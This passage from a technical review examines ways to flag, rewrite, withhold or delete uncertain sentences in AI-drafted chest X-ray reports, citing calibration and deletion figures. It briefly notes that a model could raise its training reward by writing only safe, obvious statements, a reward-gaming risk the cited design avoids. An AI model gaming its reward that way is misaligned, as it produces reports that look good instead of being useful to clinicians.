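Here q is the stated confidence, and f is 1 if the reference report supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. A supported sentence with a confidence of 0.9 adds ln(0.9) = −0.11 to the average. An unsupported one with the same confidence adds ln(0.1) = −2.30, so being confidently wrong is very costly. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula treats ratings of 0 and 10 as slightly less extreme than they are.)

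The rule's main attraction is that the model does best by being honest. Suppose a sentence has a true probability p of being correct. Its expected reward, leaving out the factor of 100, is:

E(q) = p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which simplifies to q = p. The second derivative, −p/q² − (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so the function is highest at q = p.

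If a sentence is correct with probability 0.7, the model earns −0.61 on average for stating 0.7, −0.69 for stating 0.5, and −0.76 for stating 0.9. A simpler reward would work less well. If the model earned its stated probability q for a correct sentence and 1 − q for a wrong one, stating 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average, but stating 1.0 would earn 0.70. The model would learn to state 1.0 whenever a sentence was more likely right than wrong.

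The logarithmic rule also rewards discrimination. In the earlier twenty-sentence example, the perfectly calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would receive an average of −0.673. Giving all twenty sentences a score of 0.5 would be just as well calibrated, but would receive a lower average of −0.693 because it doesn't separate the better group from the worse one.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues calculated the training loss only on the tokens that express confidence. Otherwise, the model could have increased its reward by changing the report itself, for example by writing only safe, obvious statements. The restriction seems to have worked, since the report's GREEN score barely changed, from 0.268 before training to 0.262 after. Asking for confidence ratings did lower the score slightly, since the same model scored 0.283 when it wrote only the report.

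Because f depends on the reference report, training also lowers the model's confidence in real findings that the radiologist left out.

### How accurate the ratings are

The results on MIMIC-CXR show a clear improvement from a poor starting point:

| How the model learned to rate sentences | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 0.438 | 0.558 |
| Supervised training on correctness labels | 0.446 | 0.552 |
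| ConRad | 0.239 | 0.633 |

Supervised training didn't help. Bani-Harouni and colleagues explain that it can only teach the model to reproduce the labels, which are either 0 or 1, and treats each number as an unrelated category. ConRad's reward instead penalizes a rating of 9 more than a rating of 6 when the right answer is 5.

Even so, an ECE of 0.239 means stated confidence was off by about 24 percentage points on average. A radiologist who saw a 7 beside a sentence couldn't assume the sentence had a 70% chance of being right. Whole-report ratings were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.106, but they don't show which sentence to check.

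The calibration also carried over to IU X-ray, a dataset that ConRad's training hadn't used. ECE there was 0.310 for the untrained model and 0.034 for ConRad. This is encouraging for a hospital whose patients differ from those in MIMIC-CXR. But Bani-Harouni and colleagues give no AUROC for IU X-ray, so it's unclear how well the ratings separated correct text from incorrect text. Their text also doesn't specify whether the ECE figures are for sentences or whole reports.

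In a small clinical evaluation, three raters scored every sentence of 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The team then rated each report by its average score and by whether most raters had given every sentence at least 4. ConRad's report-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.644 for the first measure and 0.610 for the second, compared with 0.519 and 0.489 for the untrained model.

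These are modest figures from a small sample. The untrained model was heavily overconfident, and its ECE of 0.842 for full acceptance suggests that at most about 16% of the reports passed, or 7 out of 50. With so few passes, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error above 0.1, so the 0.610 could easily be due to chance.

More importantly for flagging, the evaluation tested confidence in whole reports. The raters judged individual sentences, but the team didn't compare those judgments with the model's sentence ratings. No one corrected drafts with and without flags either, so the study doesn't show whether flags help a radiologist fix a report.

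### What a flagging system has to specify

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest highlighting doubtful statements, which leaves a hospital with several decisions to make.

Wang and colleagues color sentences red, orange and green. In their example, the green sentence was fully accurate but still had an uncertainty of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The colors therefore rank the sentences within one report and don't show how likely each is to be right. A busy reader could easily take green to mean "verified".

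A mark also has to look different from the hedges that radiologists write themselves. "Possible pneumonia" with a rating of 9 means the model is fairly sure that the phrase is the right thing to report, while a rating of 2 means that it probably isn't.

Another option is to grade flags by how serious the error would be. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) tested a language model as a checker of 638 radiology reports. The checker flagged 90 reports and graded 6 of them critical, 40 major and 44 minor. Most flags were for mismatches within a report, such as a conclusion that didn't fit the findings, so they weren't confidence flags. But a radiologist could use the same grades to decide which low-confidence sentence to check first.

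A single confidence threshold for flagging may not suit every kind of statement. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained models to label the terms in existing radiology reports and sent low-confidence cases to experts. To reach the same level of agreement with expert labels (0.85), the threshold had to be 0.79 for findings that were absent and 0.91 for findings that were present. For uncertain findings, such as "possible edema", agreement stayed below 0.80 at every threshold, so the team's rule sends every report that contains one to an expert. Labelling a finished report is easier than writing one from an X-ray, but the same problem could arise with AI-written drafts.

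The number of false alarms depends heavily on how good the drafts are. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged 97.4% of the sentences from the MAIRA-X system to be free of errors, compared with 97.7% for radiologist-written reports. The 97.4% isn't comparable with the 42% for ConRad's drafts, because the 42% comes from automatic matching with a reference report.

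Suppose a score flags 80% of wrong sentences and 20% of correct ones. For 1,000 sentences, this would mean:

| Share of sentences correct | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 464 | 84 | 15% |
| 97.4% | 21 | 195 | 90% |

With the better drafts, deletion would remove about nine correct sentences for every wrong one. Flagging would keep all 195 correct sentences, but a clinician would have to check each of them unnecessarily. So the case against deletion gets stronger as drafts improve, but flags also become easier to ignore.

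Leaving a sentence unmarked can tell the reader that it is safe to skim, or only that the model had no particular doubt about it. With ConRad, unmarked sentences would not be safe to skim. Only 47% of the sentences rated 6 or higher had support in the reference report, so if sentences rated below 6 were flagged, more than half of the unmarked ones would lack that support.

Wang and colleagues' report-level uncertainty scores were least informative for reports involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be an emergency. The correlation between uncertainty and GREEN was −0.08 for those reports and −0.53 overall; the ideal is −1. The researchers attribute the weak correlation to how rarely pneumothorax appeared in the training data.

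Sentence flags can't show omissions, because a missing finding has no sentence to mark. So the radiologist needs to examine the whole image even when the draft has no flags.

Some systems send doubtful sentences back to the model. In *CogRad* (2026), a sentence that scores below 0.5 makes the model try the report again, for up to two rounds, and no clinician has to act. If the flag is meant for a person, the hospital has to name that person, most naturally the radiologist who will sign the report, and define what counts as resolving a flag. Confirming, editing or removing the sentence produces a useful record, but closing a pop-up doesn't show that anyone looked at the X-ray.

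If the software allows signing while a flag is open, a hurried radiologist can sign a report without checking the doubtful sentence. If the software then removes the marks, the patient's doctor will see that sentence as an ordinary finding. If every open flag blocks signing, radiologists may click through the flags just to finish, and urgent reports could be delayed. A hospital could block signing only for the most serious flags, which would have stopped 6 of the 638 reports in the quality-assurance study instead of 90.

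### What existing products do

Companies are already testing software that drafts radiology reports. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, June 2026) covered First Read, a chest X-ray product from Aidoc. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its system in November. The designation speeds up FDA review but isn't an approval, and Harrison.ai's system is still only for investigational use in the United States. Early adopter sites in Australia have piloted the company's chest X-ray drafts, according to *Harrison.ai Draft Report Generation*.

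Harrison.ai relies on a radiologist to review, edit and approve every report, and its product descriptions don't mention marking uncertain sentences. The company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and checking flags would use up some of the time saved. Rad AI's *AI Solutions for Modern Radiology* advertises "real-time quality checks before sign-off", which could mean either a warning or a block.

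Software that writes notes from recorded doctor-patient conversations is more established, and its makers have published more about their safeguards. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a system that acts before the clinician sees the draft. One model looks for claims that the conversation doesn't support, and another component then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the alarm. In the company's example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro, and the system changes the drug in the note.

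On an internal benchmark, Abridge's detector caught 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. Abridge describes using the detector to revise the draft rather than to flag claims in it, and doesn't report how often the system changes or deletes a correct claim. Clinicians still review every note and can open the evidence behind each part. Abridge also grades unsupported claims by severity, and a flagging system could show those grades to the clinician.

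Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* for Dragon Copilot, its note-writing product, requires a clinician to validate all generated content before it enters the medical record. It recommends that the interface mark AI-generated sections and offer one-click access to the transcript. The marks show which text the AI wrote, but not how likely it is to be right. For answers to clinicians' questions, Microsoft uses a safeguards engine that filters for hallucinations and omissions, which is closer to deleting sentences than flagging them.

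AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, links every sentence of an AI-written note to the part of the conversation it came from. Its software also produces confidence scores from 0 to 1, but AWS's *MedicalScribeTranscriptItem* defines them as scores for words and phrases in the transcript. A high score for "Lexapro" means the software probably heard the word correctly, but the note could still be wrong to list Lexapro as a current medication.

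These links let clinicians check a doubtful sentence quickly, which is harder to achieve for an X-ray, where the evidence is a region of an image rather than a line of text. The links can also expire. Dragon Copilot keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, so a hospital would have to audit corrections against the original conversation within that time. The edits are easier to follow, because Microsoft provides a version history and lets clinicians compare versions of a note.

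Official guidance in England also relies on general review. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organizations to ensure that users review and approve the output before any further action. It calls for simple ways to find and correct errors without slowing clinicians down much, and it lists automation bias as a risk. It doesn't call for suppliers to mark low-confidence sentences, so a product can meet the guidance even if every sentence in a note looks the same.

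## The case for withholding the whole report or rewriting the sentence

Deletion and flagging both act on single sentences, but a doctor reads a report as a whole. In the earlier six-sentence draft, deleting the three least confident sentences leaves in an invented finding (fluid in the lung tissue) and doesn't add the feeding tube and rib fracture that the draft omitted. The result would look like an ordinary short report. If the software withholds the draft instead, a radiologist writes the report from the X-ray and has a fair chance of including all five findings.

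Withholding the report takes the radiologist's time, though, so some researchers would rather have the software repair the draft. It can regenerate the whole report, or recheck a doubtful finding and word it more cautiously.

### How Conformal Alignment chooses which drafts to approve

In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) developed a method that approves some drafts and leaves the rest to human experts, without editing any of them. They object that conformal filtering makes the text less specific, and so less useful to whoever has to act on it.

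The method needs a set of past drafts with reference reports, and a rule for calling a draft good or bad. It then works as follows:

1. Label each past draft as good or bad by comparing it with its reference report.
2. Use some of these drafts to train a predictor of whether a draft is good. In the X-ray test, this was a simple logistic regression, based on how closely ten drafts for the same X-ray resembled each other.
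3. Set the other past drafts aside as a calibration set. For each new draft, count the bad calibration drafts with a predicted score at least as high, add one, and divide by the size of the calibration set plus one. The result, p, is small if few bad drafts score that well.
4. Sort the m new drafts from the smallest p to the largest. Find the last position k at which p is no more than αk/m, and approve the first k drafts. Here α is the share of bad reports that the hospital will tolerate among the approved ones.

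Suppose there are 99 calibration drafts and ten new drafts, whose p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.21, 0.27, 0.32 and 0.38. If α is 0.2, the limits rise in steps of 0.02 from 0.02 to 0.20. The fifth draft just meets its limit of 0.10 and no later draft meets its own, so the method approves the first five. At a p-value of 0.10, about one new draft in ten should be bad and still score this well. One bad draft among the five approved would be 20%, the target set by α. With α at 0.1 the method would approve two drafts, and with α at 0.05 it would approve none.

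Conformal Alignment limits the average share of bad reports among those it approves. This guarantee is closer to what a doctor wants than the one from conformal filtering, which counts empty reports as successes. It still assumes that new drafts resemble the calibration drafts, and a batch with no approvals counts as having no bad reports.

### What counts as a good report

Gui and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR with a small drafting model built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Over 500 runs, the share of approved reports that were bad stayed close to the target, and about 500 labelled examples were enough.

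But their definition of "good" was loose. CheXbert converted each draft and its reference report into 14 yes-or-no labels, and a draft counted as good if at least 12 matched. If a patient has a collapsed lung and nothing else, a draft that calls the chest normal gets two labels wrong, the one for collapsed lung and the one for "no finding", and still passes. The labels also don't record which side a finding is on or how large it is. Gui and colleagues suggest using human labels. Fewer drafts would count as good under a stricter definition.

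In one of their examples, the method approved a draft that correctly described clear lungs and a normal heart but left out mild degenerative changes in the spine. In another, it withheld a draft that wrongly described an enlarged heart. That draft had also correctly reported widespread opacities in both lungs and suggested fluid as the cause, so a radiologist had to write those findings again. The main drawback of withholding is therefore the extra time it takes.

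The time saved by withholding whole reports depends on the drafting model. When Gui and colleagues tried the method on trivia questions with a 5% limit on bad answers, it approved about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. If a hospital had required most raters to accept every sentence of a draft before using it, radiologists would probably have had to write at least 43 of the 50 reports in ConRad's clinical evaluation themselves, and the software would have saved them little work.

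### Discarding the reports with the lowest scores

Sentence scores can also be used to decide which reports to withhold, and both RadFlag's developers and Wang and colleagues tried versions of this. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model, a type of checker first developed to grade each step of a mathematical solution. Their checker is a small language model that reads the reason for the exam, other background and the draft so far, then estimates the probability that the next sentence is correct. They trained it on about 200,000 sentences from MAIRA-2's drafts, counting a sentence as correct if an automatic labeller classified it as implied by a sentence in the reference report.

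The checker's AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.819 for a probe modelled on ReXTrust. On drafts from CheXagent, a generator that neither had seen in training, the checker's AUROC fell to 0.729 and the probe's fell to 0.411, which is worse than chance. A hospital that expects to change drafting models would have good reason to prefer the checker.

Thomas and colleagues averaged the sentence scores in each report and discarded the reports with the lowest averages. F1-CheXbert and F1-RadGraph measure how well the remaining reports match their references, on CheXbert's conditions and RadGraph's terms respectively:

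| Reports discarded | F1-CheXbert | F1-RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.222 |
| Worst 10% | 0.344 | 0.224 |
| Worst 20% | 0.358 | 0.225 |

These gains are small for the extra work. Discarding one report in five leaves F1-CheXbert well below 0.5 and hardly changes F1-RadGraph. One likely reason is that the checker doesn't take the X-ray as input. It can identify a sentence as unlikely given the patient's background, but it can't check whether this patient's lung has collapsed.

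The same scores can improve reports without withholding any. Thomas and colleagues had MAIRA-2 write 128 drafts for each X-ray, grouped the drafts that had identical CheXbert labels, and added up the scores in each group. They took the best draft from the group with the highest total. F1-CheXbert was 0.357, almost the same as after discarding 20% of reports. Choosing the draft with the highest average score gave only 0.308, so agreement between drafts seems to have mattered more than the checker's score for any one draft. Writing 128 drafts for every X-ray takes a lot of computing power.

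### Generating the draft again

When a sentence is doubtful, CogRad rewrites the whole report. *CogRad* justifies this on the grounds that sentences depend on one another. "This is unchanged," for example, refers back to an earlier finding, and replacing only one of the two could leave a contradiction. Before each new attempt, the system multiplies its abnormality scores for all regions of the image by 1.5, capped at 1, which is meant to direct more attention to areas it may have examined too little.

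Rewriting the sentence is a reasonable idea, but no experiment measured its benefit by comparing reports before and after rewriting. The team retrained the model without the training objective for its Verifier, the component that scores sentences. On the CheXpert Plus dataset, this lowered CIDEr, a measure of similarity in wording, from 0.322 to 0.273, but that comparison tests the training objective rather than the rewriting. The finished reports still had many errors. On CheXpert Plus, 44.1% of the findings and devices they mentioned were absent from the reference reports, and they missed 40.9% of those in the reference reports.

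The trigger may also be unreliable. Training pushed the Verifier's scores toward 0.9 on text from real reports, and *CogRad* describes no training on false sentences, so it's unclear why a false sentence would score below 0.5. A single low score may be a poor reason to rewrite a report. When Thomas and colleagues ranked reports by their lowest-scoring sentence instead of by their average score, discarding the worst 20% raised F1-CheXbert only to 0.343.

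Repeated attempts also give an error more chances to get past the checker. Suppose the model misreads an X-ray the same way every time, and the checker misses the error in 30% of drafts. If the checker's verdicts are independent, allowing up to two rewrites raises the chance that the error gets through from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. CogRad also stops after the second rewrite even if a sentence still scores below 0.5. *CogRad* suggests showing the scores to the clinician, which would flag the sentences still in doubt.

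### Clinical doubt and model doubt

Rewording a doubtful finding as "possible pneumonia" keeps the finding and warns the reader, but whether the wording is honest depends on whose doubt it describes.

Clinical doubt is doubt that a radiologist looking at the same X-ray would share. A hazy patch at the base of a lung might be pneumonia or partial collapse, and the radiologist may not be able to tell which from the image. Radiologists often express such doubt in their reports. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports, in which 2,066 of 14,049 findings (about one in seven) were tentative. They call such hedging "deliberate and meaningful", because doctors need to know how certain a diagnosis is.

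Model doubt is the software's uncertainty, which a radiologist looking at the same X-ray may not share. CogRad, for example, shrank the images in one of its datasets to 224 by 224 pixels, which could blur a fine fracture that a radiologist would see clearly on a diagnostic screen. If the draft mentions a "possible fracture", the patient's doctor will probably assume that the X-ray was unclear and may order a CT scan to settle a question that a radiologist could have answered in seconds.

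| | A radiologist would be sure | A radiologist would be unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is sure** | State the finding plainly | Hedge, because a plain statement would be too strong |
| **The model is unsure** | Have a radiologist check, because a hedge would mislead | Hedge, and let the radiologist confirm the wording |

A low confidence score can't distinguish an ambiguous image from a clear one that the model is unsure about. Filtering by low confidence also misses sentences where the model is confident about something the image doesn't settle. And deletion can remove warranted clinical doubt, such as a "possible pneumonia" that the radiologist would have written in the same words.

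Even a well-placed hedge is imprecise. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models rank 42 hedging phrases by certainty, then asked six doctors which phrase in each of 50 pairs sounded more certain. The doctors agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of the pairs.

### Looking at the image again

In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look at the X-ray again when it is in doubt. It first learned from about 100,000 X-rays to connect hedged phrases in radiologists' reports with the regions they described. It then learned to write a reasoning section in which it responds to a hedged sentence by selecting the region described and reconsidering. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for selecting regions that fitted its text better than random boxes of the same size.

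In one example, the model's reasoning included a small mass near the left lung that appeared to be a tumor. After re-examining the left lung, the model concluded that the region didn't look like a tumor and left the mass out of the final report. The heart "may" be enlarged in the reasoning, but the report listed "mild cardiomegaly" without a hedge, as the radiologist's report did. So the hedge in the reasoning served mainly as a signal to look again, and it didn't have to appear in the report.

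The evidence for the second look is better than the evidence for CogRad's rewriting. At the second stage of training, the model's CheXbert F1, averaged over conditions, was 13.55 out of 100 with the second look and 3.87 without it. But the original untrained model scored 4.75, so removing the second look may have disrupted the model in other ways.

The model is not very good at selecting X-rays for a second look. Chen and colleagues counted 35% of the test X-rays as needing one, and the model looked again at 64.3% of those. They give its overall rate of second looks as 51.6% in one place and 74.5% in another. With either figure, most of its second looks were at X-rays that didn't need one.

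The model also learned to hedge from radiologists' wording, so its hedges reflect where radiologists tend to hedge, not where the model tends to be wrong. Chen and colleagues call this signal coarse and suggest using radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities. The model also overuses stock hedges. It wrote "appears" 8.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 2.03 in radiologists' reports, and "suggestive of" 4.74 times, compared with 0.49. If most findings "appear" to be present, doctors can no longer use the word to identify which ones to question. No radiologists evaluated the reports, so it's unknown whether they would share the doubts expressed in them.

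### Rewriting can change how certain a finding sounds

A hospital could ask a language model to reword doubtful sentences without changing the drafting model. The risk is that the rewording makes them sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase 800 sentences from the Findings sections of MIMIC-CXR reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Another language model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. In a separate check with 129 people, that judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did.

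Between 24% and 38% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Four of the five models increased certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they decreased it, across paraphrasing and simplifying for patients. In one case, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. The models received only the text, so they had no new evidence to justify more confidence.

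Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the sentences, compared with 29.1% for Haiku.

The problem was much smaller when models rewrote or summarized a whole Findings section, and only 2% to 5% of sentences changed. Belem and colleagues treat this as an early result because they haven't checked the whole-report measure against human judgments. The figures apply more directly to a tool that rewords finished sentences than to CogRad, which writes a new draft from the image.

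In tests on scientific sentences, 50.6% of the model's paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Instructing the model to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced that share to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removed the overall bias but left many individual sentences wrong. Belem and colleagues suggest having a checker compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that changes the certainty.

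## How much correct content deletion removes in chest X-ray reports

Deleting low-confidence sentences removes correct content along with errors, but unlike rewriting, it can't make a finding sound more certain than it did before. When researchers scored sentences in chest X-ray drafts by agreement between repeated samples and deleted roughly the least confident seventh, this removed 5% to 9% of the correct content. With a model's own ratings as the score, deleting two thirds of the sentences removed more than half of the correct ones.

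### Deleting by ConRad's ratings

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested deletion on ConRad's MIMIC-CXR drafts, which came from a version of MedGemma-4B compressed to use less memory. They kept only the sentences that the model rated at least 6, at least 8, or exactly 10 out of 10. For each threshold, they give the number of sentences left and the share of those that the reference reports support (Precision GREEN).

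Multiplying those two figures gives the number of correct sentences left, and subtracting that from the starting number gives the number lost. The last three columns below come from these calculations and don't appear in the paper. Before any deletions, about 2,660 sentences were correct and 3,660 were wrong.

| Sentences kept | Number left | Share correct | Correct sentences deleted | Wrong sentences deleted | Correct sentences lost by deleting at random |
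|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rated 6 or higher | 4,634 | 47.1% | 480 (18%) | 1,210 (33%) | 710 (27%) |
| Rated 8 or higher | 2,106 | 56.0% | 1,480 (56%) | 2,730 (75%) | 1,770 (67%) |
| Rated 10 | 53 | 64.2% | 2,630 (99%) | 3,640 (99%) | 2,640 (99%) |

At a threshold of 8, deletion removes three quarters of the wrong sentences but also more than half of the correct ones, and 44% of the remaining sentences are still wrong. Deleting the same number of sentences at random instead of by rating would remove about 290 more correct ones. At the highest threshold, the difference is only about a dozen.

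The derived counts imply an AUROC of about 0.62, close to the 0.633 in the paper, so the multiplication seems sound.

As the threshold rises, deletion removes more correct sentences for each wrong one. Among sentences rated 0 to 5, 28% were correct, so deleting them removes 2.5 wrong sentences for every correct one. Among those rated 6 or 7, 40% were correct, and the ratio drops to 1.5. Among those rated 8 or 9, 56% were correct, so raising the threshold from 8 to 10 deletes more correct sentences than wrong ones.

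For GREEN not to fall, deletion must remove nearly four wrong sentences from ConRad's drafts for every correct one, and none of these ratios is that high. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report GREEN only for the highest threshold, where it falls from 0.262 to 0.097. Treating the whole test set as one long report and every unsupported sentence as invented gives rough estimates of 0.24 at a threshold of 6 and 0.16 at a threshold of 8.

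The published 0.097 probably understates the damage because it likely averages only the reports that still had text. The paper doesn't state how the team scored empty reports, but most reports must have been empty, since only 53 sentences remained, about 34 of them correct. If empty reports had counted as zero, an average of 0.097 would require a test set of at most 350 reports, with about 18 sentences each and a perfect score for every report that kept a correct sentence. That isn't plausible for chest X-rays.

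The same model without ConRad's training gives a useful contrast:

| Sentences kept | Number left | Share correct | Correct sentences deleted | Wrong sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,131 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rated 6 or higher | 6,081 | 42.6% | 1% | 1% |
| Rated 8 or higher | 5,128 | 44.7% | 12% | 20% |
| Rated 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 76% | 78% |

The untrained model rated almost everything 6 or higher, so the lowest threshold deletes only 50 sentences. The highest threshold deletes 78% of the text but raises factual precision by only about two percentage points, no more than the threshold of 8 does. At the highest threshold, the GREEN score falls from 0.268 to 0.121, and deleting by the model's ratings is hardly better than deleting at random.

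### How much a better score would save

ConRad's losses are large partly because its ranking is weak. A simple model can estimate what a better ranking would save. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong sentences each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width. Then:

Share of correct sentences lost = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share of wrong sentences removed) − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a given share. For ConRad's AUROC, the formula predicts losses of 18% and 58% at the two lower thresholds. The actual losses were 18% and 56%, so the approximation works well here.

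The next table applies the formula to the sentence checker from Thomas and colleagues, both on drafts from the generator it had trained on and on drafts from a new one:

| AUROC | Correct sentences lost when removing 33% of wrong ones | Correct sentences lost when removing 75% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.633 (ConRad) | 18% | 58% |
| 0.729 (checker, new generator) | 10% | 43% |
| 0.834 (checker, familiar generator) | 4% | 24% |

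With the best of these scores, a threshold that deletes a third of the wrong sentences from ConRad's drafts would raise GREEN from 0.26 to about 0.29. With a score whose AUROC is 0.729, deleting a third of the wrong sentences would leave GREEN about the same, and deleting 75% of them would lower it to about 0.21. So deletion could improve a draft even on a measure that counts omissions, if the score is good enough and the threshold is low.

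These are estimates, though, and nobody has run the checker on ConRad's drafts. The checker's AUROC also depends on correctness labels from a model that was right 80% of the time on its own test set.

### Deleting what an image classifier can't confirm

In the most recent removal experiment, *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) checked each draft against a separate image classifier instead of using the drafting model's confidence. The classifier labels an X-ray as showing or not showing each of 14 items, such as an enlarged heart, a medical device or "No Finding". A parser and a language model split the draft into statements, and a second language model writes a short program that looks up each statement in the classifier's results. The first language model then rewrites the report to match what the program returns. The process took about nine seconds and cost less than one cent per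 report.

Guo and colleagues tested deletion on drafts from MedGemma-4B, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Med for 4,145 images in CheXpert Plus. CheXbert extracted the 14 labels from each report before and after deletion, and the team compared them with the labels from the Findings section of the radiologist's report. For MedGemma's drafts, precision over all labels rose from 0.192 to 0.468.

Overall recall also seems to improve, from 0.285 to 0.524, even though the method mostly removes text. The increase comes from the "No Finding" label, which applied to 3,210 of the images. When the system removes an invented abnormality from a healthy patient's report, the report gains a correct "No Finding" label, which counts as a recovered finding. Recall for this label rose from 0.145 to 0.672, while recall over the other 13 labels fell from about 0.46 to 0.34.

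The losses are clearer for single findings. These approximate counts for MedGemma's drafts follow from the published precision and recall:

| Finding | Correct mentions, before and after | Wrong mentions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 32 → 15 | 340 → 30 |
| Fluid around the lung | 196 → 99 | 920 → 160 |
| Enlarged heart | 100 → 66 | 720 → 220 |
| Lung opacity | 250 → 196 | 1,340 → 350 |
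| Medical devices | 546 → 483 | 2,310 → 1,860 |

For collapsed lung, the system removed more than 300 false alarms and 17 true findings, a ratio of nearly 19 to 1. F1 rose from 0.134 to 0.208, but the 17 true findings were more than half of the collapsed lungs that the drafts had correctly reported.

Over the 13 labels, the system removed about 13 wrong mentions for every correct one. ConRad's best ratio was 2.5, but the two ratios aren't comparable. MedGemma's drafts here started with nearly six wrong mentions for each correct one, and even a poor filter removes mostly errors from such drafts. The system removed about 55% of the wrong mentions and 25% of the correct ones.

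Deletion also removed correct findings from the other two models' drafts. Recall fell from 0.786 to 0.376 for fluid around the lung in MAIRA-2's drafts, and from 0.297 to 0.059 for collapsed lung in LLaVA-Med's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking may remove true findings, and they list the lack of radiologist review as a limitation. This limitation is serious because Kontogeorgis and colleagues found no positive relationship between CheXbert's scores and radiologists' judgments.

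The counts are net changes, because the rewriting step can add findings as well as remove them. LLaVA-Med's original drafts had no correct mentions of edema (fluid in the lung tissue), but the rewritten drafts had a few.

### Counting votes across repeated drafts

Another way to decide what to keep is to generate many drafts for the same X-ray and count how many mention each finding. Zhao, Tang and colleagues did this in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (2026) with 13 generator configurations, sampling 32 reports per image. They varied how many of those reports had to mention a finding for it to be kept.

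Besides using a simple majority as the threshold, the team chose thresholds to maximize macro-F1, which averages F1 over the 14 labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. On MIMIC-CXR, this raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.064 compared with a majority vote. Micro-F1, which pools all the labels and so depends mostly on common ones, barely changed. On IU X-ray, macro-F1 rose by 0.055, but micro-F1 fell by 0.142.

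Each comparison used the same drafts and votes, so the results differ only because of the threshold. The best threshold depends on how much a hospital cares about rare findings. Zhao and colleagues point out that a vote measures how often the drafts mention a finding, not how likely the finding is to be present.

After choosing which findings to report, they either retrieved a matching report or had a model write a new one. This step sometimes removed correct findings along with false ones, a loss that a vote count doesn't measure. A system that rewrites a report after filtering it, as CheXPoT does, can therefore lose correct content in both steps.

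### Two deletion experiments from 2024

Two studies deleted sentences that repeated drafts didn't support. Their drafting models are now well out of date, but the experiments show the effect of a filter that deletes only a small part of the text.

Wang and colleagues scored each sentence by how consistently its RadGraph terms recurred in ten sampled reports:

Uncertainty = average over the ten reports of (1 − share of the sentence's terms that appear in that report)

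RadGraph finds no terms in some sentences, such as one about a patient's earlier chest surgery. Wang and colleagues give these sentences the maximum uncertainty and the lowest possible precision, because most of them refer to earlier exams that don't exist. Deletion therefore removes them first, including any that are true. The rule also inflates the 82.9% rate at which the least consistent sentence was the least accurate, because it assigns these sentences both values.

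The team removed between 3% and 13% of sentences across the dataset:

| Sentences removed | RadGraph precision | RadGraph recall | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.180 | 0.294 |
| Most uncertain 5% | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.293 |
| Most uncertain 9% | 0.224 | 0.175 | 0.290 |
| Most uncertain 13% | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.288 |
| Random 13% | 0.217 | 0.158 | Not given |

Removing the most uncertain 13% reduced recall by about 5%, compared with 12% for random removal. Precision rose by about 6%, so the combined RadGraph score barely changed. GREEN fell by only 2%, far less than in ConRad's experiment, but the filter had also deleted far less. Without a random baseline for GREEN, it's hard to know how much the uncertainty score helped limit that drop.

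Rejecting whole reports looked much better than removing sentences. When Wang and colleagues discarded the most uncertain 20% of RaDialog's reports, average GREEN rose by 10%, and by 9.2% for a second generator. But that average leaves out the discarded reports, whereas the average after sentence removal covers every report. If RaDialog's reports started at 0.294, the remaining ones averaged about 0.32 and the discarded ones about 0.18. Counting the discarded reports as zero would lower the overall average to about 0.26, so rejection helps only if someone writes the missing reports.

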